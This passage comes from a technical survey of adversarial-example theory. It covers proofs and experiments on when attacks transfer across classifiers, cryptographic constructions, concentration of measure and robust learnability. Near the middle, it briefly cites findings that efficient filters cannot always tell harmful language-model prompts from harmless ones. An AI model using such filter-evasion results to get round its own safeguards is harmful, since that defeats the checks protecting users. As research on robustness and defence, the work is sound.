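The theorem that the game has a balance point needs two conditions that neural networks don't meet. The generator must be able to produce any alteration within the budget, and the family must be *convex*, meaning that averaging the outputs of two members gives another member. Linear classifiers built on fixed features form a convex family, but the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same architecture. Bose and colleagues argue that large networks come close enough to meeting the conditions, but they leave open whether gradient training ever reaches the balance point. In practice, the representative classifier is whatever network training produced, and the target may be a better classifier.

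In experiments on CIFAR-10, a generator trained against one architecture, VGG-16, raised the error of four other normally trained architectures to between 85% and 96%, while the best rival method reached 59% to 65%. Against a publicly available adversarially trained network, it raised the error only from 12.9% on unaltered images to 21.6%. That was still the best result of any attack tested, but a worst-case guarantee can be no stronger than the result against the most resistant member of the family, which here was an increase of 8.7 percentage points.

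### Every learner within a computing budget

A proof about a family of architectures leaves out most learning rules. A proof can instead cover every learning procedure and limit only the resources each one uses. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) took this approach two years before the paper on compute and transfer, which has the same first author.

Both papers represent attackers and defenders as *circuits*, networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which is roughly the running time of the program it represents. The results cover any learning rule that fits within the size limit, whether it trains a neural network, grows a decision tree or uses a method not yet invented. There are only finitely many circuits of a given size, so von Neumann's theorem applies directly, without assuming that a family is convex.

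The setup also addresses the use of a lookup table to patch a known attack. A circuit can have facts built into it, so a circuit for one fixed task could store the answers. To prevent this, the setup picks the data distribution and the true labels at random after the players fix their circuits, so the circuits can learn about them only from examples. A limited circuit can also store only a limited table.

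Głuch and colleagues proved in 2024 that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following.

- A *watermark*, which helps an owner to expose copies of a classifier. The owner publishes an accurate classifier and prepares questions that look like natural inputs. Anyone who has the classifier but few resources of their own gets too many of these questions wrong, while someone with the owner's resources can answer them.
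- A *defence*, which is an accurate classifier together with a way to flag suspicious questions. Any sufficiently small attacker either fails to cause many errors or gets flagged.
- A *transferable attack*, whose questions look natural and cause too many errors in every defender, including defenders as large as the attacker.

For a task that a circuit of size $S$ can learn, the watermark and the defence work against opponents slightly smaller than $\sqrt S$. The proof uses a game between circuits that plant watermarks and circuits that try to remove them. If the removers do well at equilibrium, their strategy gives a defence. If they do badly, there are natural-looking questions that small circuits cannot answer. These questions form a watermark if some larger circuit can answer them, and a transferable attack if none can.

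Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this. If a defence exists under their assumptions, a budget of about $T^2$ is enough to build one against an attacker with budget $T$. Against an attacker limited to a million steps, that is roughly a trillion steps, though some tasks have defences that need far fewer.

### Simple tasks have a defence

Some tasks, those whose true rule belongs to a family of low *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, have a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the family can label in every possible way. For example, a cutoff rule labels a number "yes" if it is at or above the cutoff and "no" otherwise. A single number can get either label, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so the family of cutoff rules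 has VC dimension 1.

Gluch and colleagues use this family to show how such a defence works. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, all equally common, and in the training data the highest number labelled "no" is 412 and the lowest labelled "yes" is 421. Every cutoff from 413 to 421 fits the data. These cutoffs disagree only about the eight numbers from 413 to 420, so the defender picks any one of the cutoffs as the classifier and flags those eight numbers.

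The true cutoff also fits the data, so the classifier can be wrong only where two fitting cutoffs disagree. The defender therefore flags every possible error. If an attacker sends only those eight numbers, the defender flags every one, compared with 0.8% of natural inputs. More computing power doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier makes no mistakes anywhere else.

In 2024 Głuch and colleagues proved that a defence like this exists for every family of bounded VC dimension, and that the resources it needs grow polynomially with the dimension and with the accuracy required. This rules out a transferable attack against defenders with enough resources to run it. But the true rule must belong to a family that the defender knows, and the family must be small enough for the data to identify the rule. Neither condition is easy to meet for photographs. Głuch and colleagues note that the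 families behind deep networks are so rich that the standard guarantees of learning theory provide little information about them.

### Attack or defence

In 2026 Gluch and colleagues removed the watermark from the list. In their version the defender receives an input $x$ and returns a label $y$ and a flag $r$, which is 1 if the input looks suspicious. An attack is transferable if every defender up to a given size satisfies both

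$$\Pr[y \neq h(x)] \ge c \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl|\Pr[r = 1 \mid \text{attack}] - \Pr[r = 1 \mid \text{natural}]\bigr| < s,$$

where $h(x)$ is the true label of the input that the attacker sent. The defender errs at a rate of at least $c$, and flags attacked inputs about as often as natural ones.

An *adversarial defence* reverses the order of play. The defender first publishes an accurate classifier and a rule for flagging inputs, keeping only some random numbers private. Each attacker up to a given size then either causes few errors or noticeably changes how often inputs are flagged.

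The theorem covers every classification task that circuits of size about $\sqrt S$ can learn. At least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size proportional to $S$ that beats every defender of size below about $\sqrt S$;
- an adversarial defence of size proportional to $S$ that withstands every attacker of size below about $\sqrt S$.

So if every defence of size $S$ loses to some small attacker, even a different one for each defence, then at a quadratic gap in resources a single large attack beats all the small defenders.

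The proof again uses a game, this time between all attackers and all defenders of size about $\sqrt S$. The defender's score is the chance of labelling the attacker's input correctly plus a measure of how well the flags separate attacked inputs from natural ones. By von Neumann's theorem, each side has a best random strategy, but it might mix far too many circuits to build into one attack.

A result by Lipton and Young from 1994 solves this problem. The new attack chooses with equal probability among $k$ attackers drawn at random from the best mix. Against any one defender, the chance that this smaller mix does noticeably worse than the full one shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. There are about $2^{m \log m}$ circuits of size $m$, so a $k$ of roughly $m \log m$ is enough to work against all of them. Combining $m \log m$ circuits of size $m$ into a single circuit takes about $m^2$ gates,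 ignoring logarithmic factors, which accounts for the quadratic gap.

If the defender's score at the balance point is low, the small mix of attackers is the transferable attack. If the score is high, the defender trains an ordinary classifier $f$ to publish and keeps the small mix of defenders as a checker. Depending on a private coin toss, the defender flags either the inputs that the checker marks as suspicious or those where the checker's label differs from $f$'s. On natural inputs, $f$ and the checker are usually both right, so they rarely disagree. On an attacked input, the checker tends either to detect the attack or to label the input correctly, and in the second case any error by $f$ shows up as a disagreement.

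Gluch and colleagues call this good news either way, because defenders can either use the defence or stop looking for one. But the attack would be serious, and the defence could be weak. If a task is learnable to within 1% error, then by one version of the theorem the attack makes every small defender err on at least 10% of its inputs while changing the flag rate by less than one percentage point. The defence guarantees only that each small attacker either causes less than 25% error or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points on average. If the rule flags one natural input in ten, noticing a change that small takes roughly a hundred million inputs. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a given task has the attack or the defence, and the proof gives no practical way to find either.

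### An attack that hides the answer

Głuch and colleagues showed in 2024 that defences don't always exist, using a task built from encryption. Its inputs are points on a circle, half of them encrypted, and a line through the centre separates the two classes. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and sends encrypted points close to it. Defenders make most of their mistakes there, but can't tell that these inputs are hard. The effect is modest, since a defender with far more data errs on about 5% of the attacked inputs when the attacker has learned the line to within 1%. The task is also not quite classification, because the labels are encrypted too and each label has many valid encryptions.

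In 2026 Gluch and colleagues found a simpler and much stronger example. It uses *public-key encryption*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. If the scheme is secure, an efficient program that sees only the public key and an encrypted bit cannot guess the bit noticeably better than chance.

Each natural input in this task has three parts:

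$$x = \bigl(\text{public key},\;\; y,\;\; \text{locked copy of } y\bigr),$$

where $y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true label of any input with the right public key is the bit inside the lock. On natural inputs the visible bit always matches the locked one, so the task is trivial to learn. A classifier that copies the middle part never errs.

The attacker takes a natural input and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the attacker flips the visible bit, and otherwise leaves the input alone.

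| Visible bit | Locked bit | True label | Could occur naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

All four rows are now equally common, so the visible bit is no longer connected with the true label, and the copying classifier is wrong half the time. A cleverer learner can't do better, because the only remaining evidence about the label is inside the lock. Flagging doesn't help either, because a defender who could tell the last two rows from the first two could also work out the locked bit.

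The coin toss is essential because if the attacker always flipped the visible bit, a learner that knew about the attack could reverse its answers and get every attacked input right, just as a learner can undo an attack that makes two bell curves swap places. With the coin toss, the attack resembles merging the two classes. Inputs with a locked 0 and inputs with a locked 1 don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, yet no efficient learner can tell them apart.

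More training data doesn't help the learner, because anyone with the public key can make natural examples by encrypting random bits. Extra examples therefore contain no information about the secret key that the learner couldn't have generated itself. A lookup table fails too, because secure encryption gives a different result each time the same bit is encrypted, so attacked inputs almost never repeat. The attacker needs only one natural input and a coin, and doesn't need to know anything about the defender. For this task, one attack reduces every efficient learner to guessing, and the attacker doesn't need more computing power than the defender.

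A learner that has the secret key can decrypt the bit and answer perfectly, and a learner with unlimited computing time can find the bit by brute force. The adversarial Bayes error of this task under this attack is therefore zero, and whether the attack succeeds against every learning rule depends on whether the rule has to run in a reasonable time. The result also assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

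Some assumption of this sort seems unavoidable. Głuch and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for attackers no larger than the defenders, any task with a transferable attack yields two different sources of data that are easy to sample from but that no efficient program can tell apart. Natural and attacked inputs are such a pair, because a good classifier is usually right about the natural ones and often wrong about the attacked ones. These pairs are closely related to the random-looking numbers that encryption depends on, so a task with a transferable attack is never computationally simple.

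### How far this is from a stop sign

The same trick can make almost any task vulnerable. Gluch and colleagues take any classification task, such as telling stop signs from speed limit signs, and attach a public key and a locked 0 to every input. They define the true label as the original label if the lock contains 0 and the opposite label if it contains 1. Natural inputs keep their labels, so the new task is exactly as learnable as the old one. If an attacker locks a random bit instead, every efficient learner can only guess the label.

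The stop sign is no harder to recognise than before, since the photograph is just as clear and a person would still read STOP. The right answer changed only because the designer of the task decided that a locked 1 reverses it. Natural inputs never contain a locked 1, so ordinary data don't constrain the right answer for inputs that do. The theorem takes the true label of every possible input as given, and the attack works by moving to inputs whose label depends on a secret.

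Sometimes a label depends on content the classifier cannot read. For example, a mail filter may see an encrypted attachment described as an invoice. In ordinary mail the description is usually accurate, so a filter that relies on it is usually right. But a criminal can give a harmful attachment the same description, and the recipient, who has the password, will open it. No filter can tell the two messages apart without the password, however its makers trained it.

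In attacks on photographs, a perturbation budget keeps the altered image close to a natural one, whereas Gluch and colleagues let the attacker send any input. To offset this advantage, they let the defender flag inputs. Flagging an input doesn't excuse a wrong answer, but an attack doesn't count as transferable if defenders flag its inputs more often than natural ones. Many attacks on image classifiers have never had to pass such a test. Faint but unusual noise might fool every network in an experiment and still be easy for a separate program to detect.

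In some research that also sets a perturbation budget, limits on computing power can help either the attacker or the learner. As Gluch and colleagues recount, Bubeck and others (2019) constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it. Garg and others (2020) used digital signatures, which an efficient attacker can't forge, to build classifiers that resist every efficient attacker, even though no classifier resists an attacker with unlimited computing power.

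Nobody has shown that ordinary image recognition hides anything like a bit locked with a secret key. People have limited computing power and no such key, yet they recognise the attacked photographs, which is a reason to doubt that the difficulty for networks is cryptographic. Among the results that Gluch and colleagues cite, the closest to deployed systems is from Ball and others (2025), who show that for concrete language models, harmful prompts can be impossible for any efficient filter to tell from harmless ones.

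### Tasks with many right answers

The proof that every task has an attack or a defence relies on each input having one correct label. If the checker and the published classifier give an input different labels, one of them must be wrong. In a *generative* task, such as writing a summary, two different answers can both be fine, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. Each question has a level, which certifies that somebody has carried out that many steps of a long calculation that working in parallel does not shorten much. A valid answer must carry the calculation further, from level $\ell$ to at least $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$, so a question at level 100 needs an answer at level 110 or higher. Natural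 questions nearly all have low levels, and half of them are encrypted in a way that hides the level but still allows computation on the contents.

No published model is safe on this task. A valid answer is also a question at a higher level, so the attacker can give the model a question, use its answer as the next question, and repeat. Training with a budget of $S$ cannot prepare the model to give answers far beyond level $S$, and the attacker reaches that point in about $2\sqrt S$ rounds. When the model fails on a question, the attacker encrypts that question and sends it, mixed with natural ones to keep the usual proportion of encrypted questions. The model errs on at least about a quarter of the attacker's inputs, and the flagging rule cannot detect the attack.

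But no single attack beats every defender either, although every published model has an attack that beats it. A defender who waits for the question can start from the point the question has reached and carry out the next $\sqrt\ell$ steps. An attacker with a budget proportional to $S$ can't produce a valid question much above level $S$, so about $\sqrt S$ steps are always enough for this defender to withstand an attack of that size.

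The result depends on limiting how much computation a published model may do per question. If the model could carry out $\sqrt S$ steps itself, the defender could publish it. The proof also needs stronger cryptographic assumptions than the three-part task does. Gluch and colleagues connect the result with experiments by Zaremba and others (2025), in which language models resisted more attacks when they had more time to reason. The parallel is loose, because the defender in the proof runs a separate calculation and doesn't use the trained model.

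Nobody knows whether a quadratic advantage, or any polynomial one, guarantees either an attack or a defence for generative tasks. It is also unknown whether a classification task can lack both when the advantage is smaller than quadratic. The trick of waiting for the question can't settle the classification question, because when each input has a single right answer, a defender can use the late calculation as a checker and publish the result as an ordinary defence.

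## Proofs about particular classifiers and learning rules

Several theorems from 2018 prove that, for some kinds of data, if a classifier makes even occasional mistakes, almost every input is close to one it gets wrong. An attacker who can inspect the classifier first may therefore not need to merge two classes or rely on a secret key. The attack may be different for each classifier, so these theorems support the claim that every learner has some attack that beats it, but not that one attack beats every learner.

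### Why a mistake is always nearby

Suppose each input is a sequence of 10,000 fair coin tosses. About half of all sequences have at most 5,000 heads. Most of the others exceed that by only a few dozen, because the standard deviation is 50. Changing up to 155 tosses, or 1.6% of the sequence, therefore brings 99.9% of all sequences into the set with at most 5,000 heads.

*Concentration of measure* is the fact that almost all inputs lie near any set that contains half of the probability. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie more than $b$ changes away from such a set. For $n$ independent tosses, $\alpha(b)$ is at most $2e^{-b^2/n}$, which is tiny once $b$ is a few times $\sqrt n$.

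Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use this to prove a theorem about classifiers. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of $E$, and choose $b_1$ so that $\alpha(b_1) < \varepsilon$. The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose that at most half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ changes of an error. The remaining inputs, $S$, then have at least half of the probability, so all but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of inputs lie within $b_1$ changes of $S$. Since $E$ is larger than that share, some error must lie within $b_1$ changes of a member of $S$. But $S$ contains only inputs with no error that close, so this is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs must therefore lie within $b_1$ changes of an error.
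2. Those inputs are themselves a set with more than half of the probability. Another $b_2$ changes therefore reach all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of all inputs.

If a classifier errs on 1% of the sequences of 10,000 coin tosses, each of the two steps takes at most 231 changes, so an attacker who changes 462 tosses can raise the error rate to at least 99%. With a million tosses, the same attack needs 4,620 changes, less than half a percent of the input. For coin tosses, an exact *isoperimetric inequality*, which identifies the sets that grow most slowly when nearby points are added, roughly halves these numbers. Mahloujifar and colleagues' version is less precise but covers many more kinds of data, including any list of independent measurements.

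In these proofs, an error means giving the altered input a label other than its own correct one, so a classifier with no errors is immune. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an earlier study of two classes on concentric spheres, concludes that the real puzzle is why models make a small number of ordinary errors. But reducing those errors makes attacks harder only slowly. If the error rate on coin sequences falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the number of changes needed in the first step of the proof rises only from 231 to 381.

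The attacker has to know where the errors are. Suppose one classifier errs only on the 1% of sequences with the fewest heads, and another errs only on the 1% with the most. Starting from 5,000 heads, about 116 changes are enough to fool either of them, but the attacker must turn heads into tails for the first and tails into heads for the second. No sequence is in both error regions, so no altered input fools both classifiers. (Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same argument to training data, which is a matter for poisoning attacks.)

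### Classes that fill the space

A related argument works even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) count an attack as successful if the classifier's answer differs from the class of the *original* input. They start with inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of that surface.

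The other labels then cover at least half of the sphere, so nearly every point is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The only safe points are those deeper than $\varepsilon$ inside the region for the class, and they make up a tiny share of the sphere. Members of the class might be unusually common at exactly those points, so the bound includes a factor $V$, the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the sphere. A random member of the class is either misclassified already or open to attack with probability at least

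$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Suppose the class is spread evenly over half of the sphere in 1,001 dimensions, so that $V = 2$. A budget of 0.1 is enough to attack 99.2% of its members, although opposite points on the sphere are 3.14 apart. But if the class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the sphere, $V$ is 1,000 and the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. When there are two classes, the theorem may also apply to only one of them.

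Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The density matters even more here. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph varied independently over half of its range. The highest density would be $2^{3072}$ times that of an even spread, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for straight-line budgets below about 18.4, which is more than ten times the length of the usual change of 8 out of 255 to every colour value. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, which concentrates a class further.

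High dimension alone therefore does not make images vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues show this by enlarging the MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height doubles both the change needed to fool every classifier and the image's length as a vector, so the needed change stays the same relative to the image. Yet a normally trained network was far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and this added weakness came from the training.

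Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly as many values. Networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, even after adversarial training. They suggest that photographs are more spread out, which would lower the limit on robustness for every classifier. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because networks might be worse at learning photographs. In the pairing calculations, CIFAR-10 classes were hard to merge at budgets where networks already failed.

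### One perturbation for two classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the condition on density with a condition on how the images arise. They assume that a *generator* turns $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve, into an image. The generator must be smooth, so that changing the random numbers by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most $L$. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images on which an attack of length $\eta$ can change the classifier's answer is at least

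$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of the random numbers, their average length is at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. With $L = 1$ and $d = 10{,}001$, an attack of length 2 is enough for most images, although their average length is at least 100.

The theorem covers any way of assigning labels, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues therefore accept that if people's labels really are robust to small changes in an image, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs.

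The paper computes the bound for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator with 100 random inputs, and compares it with the size of the attacks that fooled real networks. The table gives the attack size, as a share of the image's length, that was enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of the images.

| | Attack size |
|---|---|
| **Guaranteed to work on any classifier** | 10% |
| **Worked on an adversarially trained network** | 0.2% |
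| **Worked on a normally trained network** | 0.02% |

The networks failed against attacks 50 to 500 times smaller than those the theorem guarantees will succeed. Fawzi and colleagues believe their bound is loose, which may account for some of the gap. The rest must come from weaknesses in these particular networks that a better classifier could avoid.

They also show that any classifier can be improved this way by replacing each input with the closest image the generator can produce, then classifying that image. The new classifier gives the same answers as the old one on every generated image, but fooling it takes a change at least half as large as the one needed to turn the image into another *generated* image with a different answer. For the normally trained network in the table, this would raise the attack size from 0.02% to about 0.3%, if the measured attacks are close to the smallest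 possible and the search for the closest image is exact. Two classifiers can therefore agree on all ordinary data and still differ greatly in how large a change it takes to fool them.

Another of their theorems concerns a single perturbation that fools two classifiers. Suppose the classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images. For each label, consider the set of images to which neither classifier gives that label. If this set has at least half of the probability, nearly every image is close to it, and moving an image that both classifiers give that label into the set changes both answers. The guarantee is the same as for one classifier, minus $2\delta$. If both classifiers err on at most 1% of images, then $\delta$ is at most 2% and the guarantee falls by at most four percentage points.

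Fawzi and colleagues say that attackers could in principle fool different models with one "classifier-agnostic" perturbation. This claim is stronger than the theorem, where the perturbation depends on the image and on both classifiers. The same proof can handle $m$ classifiers, but the penalty grows to $2(m-1)\delta$ if each of the others disagrees with the first on a share $\delta$ of images. With 5% disagreement, the penalty reaches 1 at eleven classifiers, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The proof cannot cover all learners, because some of them disagree with each other on nearly every image.

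### When the data fill very little space

People recognise attacked photographs, so at least one robust classifier for photographs seems to exist. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) reconciles this with the earlier theorems. It calls a class of data *concentrated* if nearly all of it lies in an exponentially small part of the space. Concentration in this sense can help the defender, unlike concentration of measure, which helps the attacker.

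They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated. An input is safe only if it is farther than the attack budget from the edge of the region with its label, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that far from the edge. For example, reducing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions from 1 to 0.99 leaves only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume. Most of a class can therefore be safe only if most of it fits into the small volume far enough from the edge.

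Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that hardly any of each class lies within twice the attack budget of the regions where the other classes concentrate. An attacker can then almost never move inputs from two classes to the same point, so a robust classifier exists.

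One of their examples uses the same sphere as Shafahi and colleagues. In one class, a point's distance from a pole is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and a flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the two. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut. In high dimensions, almost none of the second class lies near enough to the pole to be pushed the other way, so the overall error under attack is about 5%. The theorem for spread-out classes still holds, but it guarantees nothing here because the first class is so dense at the pole.

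Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists. They give no general method for finding one from training examples, and whether a learner finds one can depend on its learning rule.

### Rules that must pick a flawed classifier

Many learning rules are *proper*, meaning that they choose from a fixed class of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture. An *improper* rule may return a classifier from outside the class. In ordinary learning, a proper rule can learn any class of finite VC dimension by picking a member that fits the data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that, under attack, some of these classes can be learned only by an improper rule.

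Their construction can be illustrated with stop signs. Suppose there are 300 photographs of stop signs, different enough that the attacker cannot turn any two of them into the same picture. Every classifier in the class labels all 300 correctly, but for each of exactly 100 of them, it mislabels one altered version within the attacker's budget. The class contains one classifier for every possible choice of 100 photographs, and no two classifiers mislabel the same altered picture.

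Suppose we secretly pick one of these classifiers and draw the data only from the 200 signs where it has no blind spot. The class then contains a classifier that is perfectly robust on this data. The learner sees 100 of the 200 signs and must return a classifier.

All the classifiers agree on the unaltered photographs, so the learner can tell from the examples only that certain signs are in use. A proper learner can choose a classifier with no blind spots next to the 100 signs it has seen, but that classifier must still have 100 blind spots among the other 200 signs. Half of those signs are in use, and the learner cannot tell which half. On average, 50 blind spots are next to signs in use, so an attacker can cause errors on a quarter of the data.

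An improper learner can avoid the problem by answering "stop sign" every time, which no member of the class does. That answer is right for all these photographs and every alteration of them. A majority vote among three members also works, because no two of them share a blind spot and so at most one is wrong about any given altered picture.

With enough examples, a proper learner would see all 200 signs in use. The full proof therefore combines versions of the problem for every sample size. For any proper rule and any sample size, there is some set of data on which the rule has at least a one in seven chance of returning a classifier with more than 12.5% error under attack. The VC dimension of the whole class is at most 1, so without an attacker it would be among the easiest to learn.

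Montasser and colleagues then prove that for any class of finite VC dimension and any set of allowed alterations, there is an improper rule that uses voting and does almost as well under attack as the best member of the class. In the simplest case, where some member is perfectly robust, the rule fits members to small groups of training examples, giving more weight to altered inputs that earlier members got wrong. It stops when, for each alteration of each training example, at least five ninths of the chosen members are right, and it returns their majority vote.

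Their theorem gives a number of examples, not a computing time, and in the worst case that number grows exponentially with the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) continues this line of work by studying bagging, an older voting method that trains each member on a random resample of the data.

The attacker in these theorems sees the finished classifier and looks for its blind spots. The proper and improper learners receive the same examples and face the same allowed alterations, but the attack succeeds only against the proper ones. But the class was designed for the proof so that every classifier in it has many blind spots, and few engineers would choose such a class.

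### What gradient training finds in clustered data

A more natural example comes from ordinary neural network training. Researchers have long known that some networks with random weights are easy to fool, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends such results to a type of network common in image recognition. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) instead study networks whose weights come from training.

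The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each labelled $+1$ or $-1$. The cluster centres all lie $\sqrt d$ from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions. The network has two layers and uses the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains the network on a standard loss.

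Suppose the data form 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, each almost a single point, with exactly perpendicular centres. Each centre is 100 from the origin and 141 from every other centre. One robust network for these data has one neuron for each cluster, which is active only when the input is close to that cluster. To change the network's answer at a cluster centre, an attacker must move the input a distance of 71, halfway to a cluster with the other label.

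Compare this with a linear classifier that adds up evidence from every cluster:

$$f(x) = \frac1d \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\, \mu_j \cdot x,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ its label. At a centre with label $+1$, the value of $f$ is 1. Now subtract a hundredth of $y_j\mu_j$ for every cluster at once. Each of the 100 small changes lowers $f$ by 0.01, which brings it to zero. Because the directions are perpendicular, the whole change has a length of only 10. Anything slightly longer changes the answer.

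| Classifier | Change needed at a cluster centre |
|---|---|
| **Linear sum over all clusters** | 10 |
| **One neuron per cluster** | 71 |
| **Nearest training example** | 71 |

Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow leads to networks that resemble the linear classifier in this respect. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow moves towards solutions that fit the data with small weights. Every cluster then contributes a comparable amount to the network, so the network responds to changes along all the cluster directions together. It classifies new examples correctly, but a perturbation of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes its answer on almost all of them if both labels have a sizeable share of the clusters.

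The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_j y_j \mu_j$, so an attacker can compute it from the cluster centres and labels without seeing the network. The attacker subtracts it from inputs labelled $+1$ and adds it to inputs labelled $-1$. For these data, the perturbation is both universal (it works on almost every input) and transferable (it works on every network that gradient flow can reach, whatever the network's width or starting weights).

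But the attack does not succeed against every learning rule. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example also classifies new inputs correctly, and changing its answer takes a perturbation comparable to the distance between clusters. In the example, a shift of length 10 leaves each input far closer to its own cluster than to any other. The attack's success therefore depends on the model, even though both rules are accurate and learn from the same data.

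The theorem covers only plain training of two-layer networks on data whose clusters are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. Adversarial training or a small change to the network might give a different result. Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU with a version that raises the signal to a power and found that gradient flow on clustered data can then produce a robust network.

A simple calculation suggests why. A neuron of fixed length that points equally towards four perpendicular clusters responds to each with half the strength it would have if it pointed at that cluster alone. With an ordinary ReLU, its total response over the four clusters is $4 \times \tfrac12 = 2$, so it responds more in total than a neuron that points at a single cluster, whose total is 1. If the network cubes each response, the total for the spread-out neuron is only $4 \times \tfrac18 = \tfrac12$, and the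 larger total comes from pointing at a single cluster, as the neurons in the robust network do.

### Directions that classifiers share

Linear classifiers trained by different methods can share an attack direction. Let $x$ be a photograph of a stop sign and $z$ a photograph of a speed limit sign. Any linear classifier that gets both right has a score $f$ with $f(x) > 0 > f(z)$. Because $f$ is linear, it falls steadily along the straight line from $x$ to $z$. The direction $z - x$ is therefore an attack direction against every such classifier, however it was trained.

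The classifiers can still change their answers at different distances. One might do so a tenth of the way to $z$, and another only just before $z$, when the picture already looks like a speed limit sign. A shared direction gives a useful attack only if every classifier's boundary lies within the perturbation budget. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that shared attack directions exist for linear classifiers that separate the same data, and extended the result to broad families of two-layer networks.

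In general, the direction that raises a network's loss fastest changes from input to input. *TRS* (2021) uses properties of two models to derive upper and lower bounds on how well attacks transfer between them, and proposes training ensembles with dissimilar gradients and smooth losses to make transfer harder. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a lower bound of this kind, based on smoothness and gradient similarity. These bounds apply to a given pair of models, so they cannot guarantee that an attack will transfer to an unexamined model.

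Accurate classifiers can also rely on features that share no attack direction. Suppose each input has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first two are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is their product $ab$. The third number equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. We fit two models to these data by least squares, one linear and one that can also use products of the inputs.

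Neither $a$ nor $b$ alone correlates with the label, so the linear model uses only $c$, which makes it 95% accurate. The quadratic model uses only the product $ab$, which predicts the label perfectly. An attacker must push $c$ past zero, a change of slightly more than 1, to fool the linear model, and must push $a$ or $b$ past zero to fool the quadratic model. An attacker who can move an input a straight-line distance of up to 1.2 can fool either model on any input, but cannot fool both on an input that both originally got right, because making both changes would require a distance of more than 1.41.

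*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr and others, 2017) used a similar idea to build an image task on which attacks fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. Tramèr and others altered handwritten digits by adding a pattern that only the quadratic model could use. Each model was still vulnerable to attacks made for it. This one task disproves the claim that attacks always transfer between accurate models trained on the same data. But because they designed it to make transfer fail, it provides little evidence about how often transfer fails on ordinary photographs.

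## Transfer experiments between neural networks

Bounding the transfer between two models requires examining both of them. An attacker who cannot see the target has to try the attack to find out whether it transfers. Researchers have done this for thousands of pairs of neural networks, and they usually report the results in a *transfer matrix*.

### Reading a transfer matrix

To make a transfer matrix, researchers choose several networks and a set of test images. They use full access to one network, the surrogate, to compute an altered version of each image. They then submit the altered images to every network and count each network's errors. They repeat the process with each of the other networks as the surrogate.

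*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with four adversarially trained image classifiers. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are *convolutional networks*, which slide small filters across the picture. ViT-B and Swin-B are *transformers*, which cut the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The attack was projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 4/255 of the pixel range. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each target.

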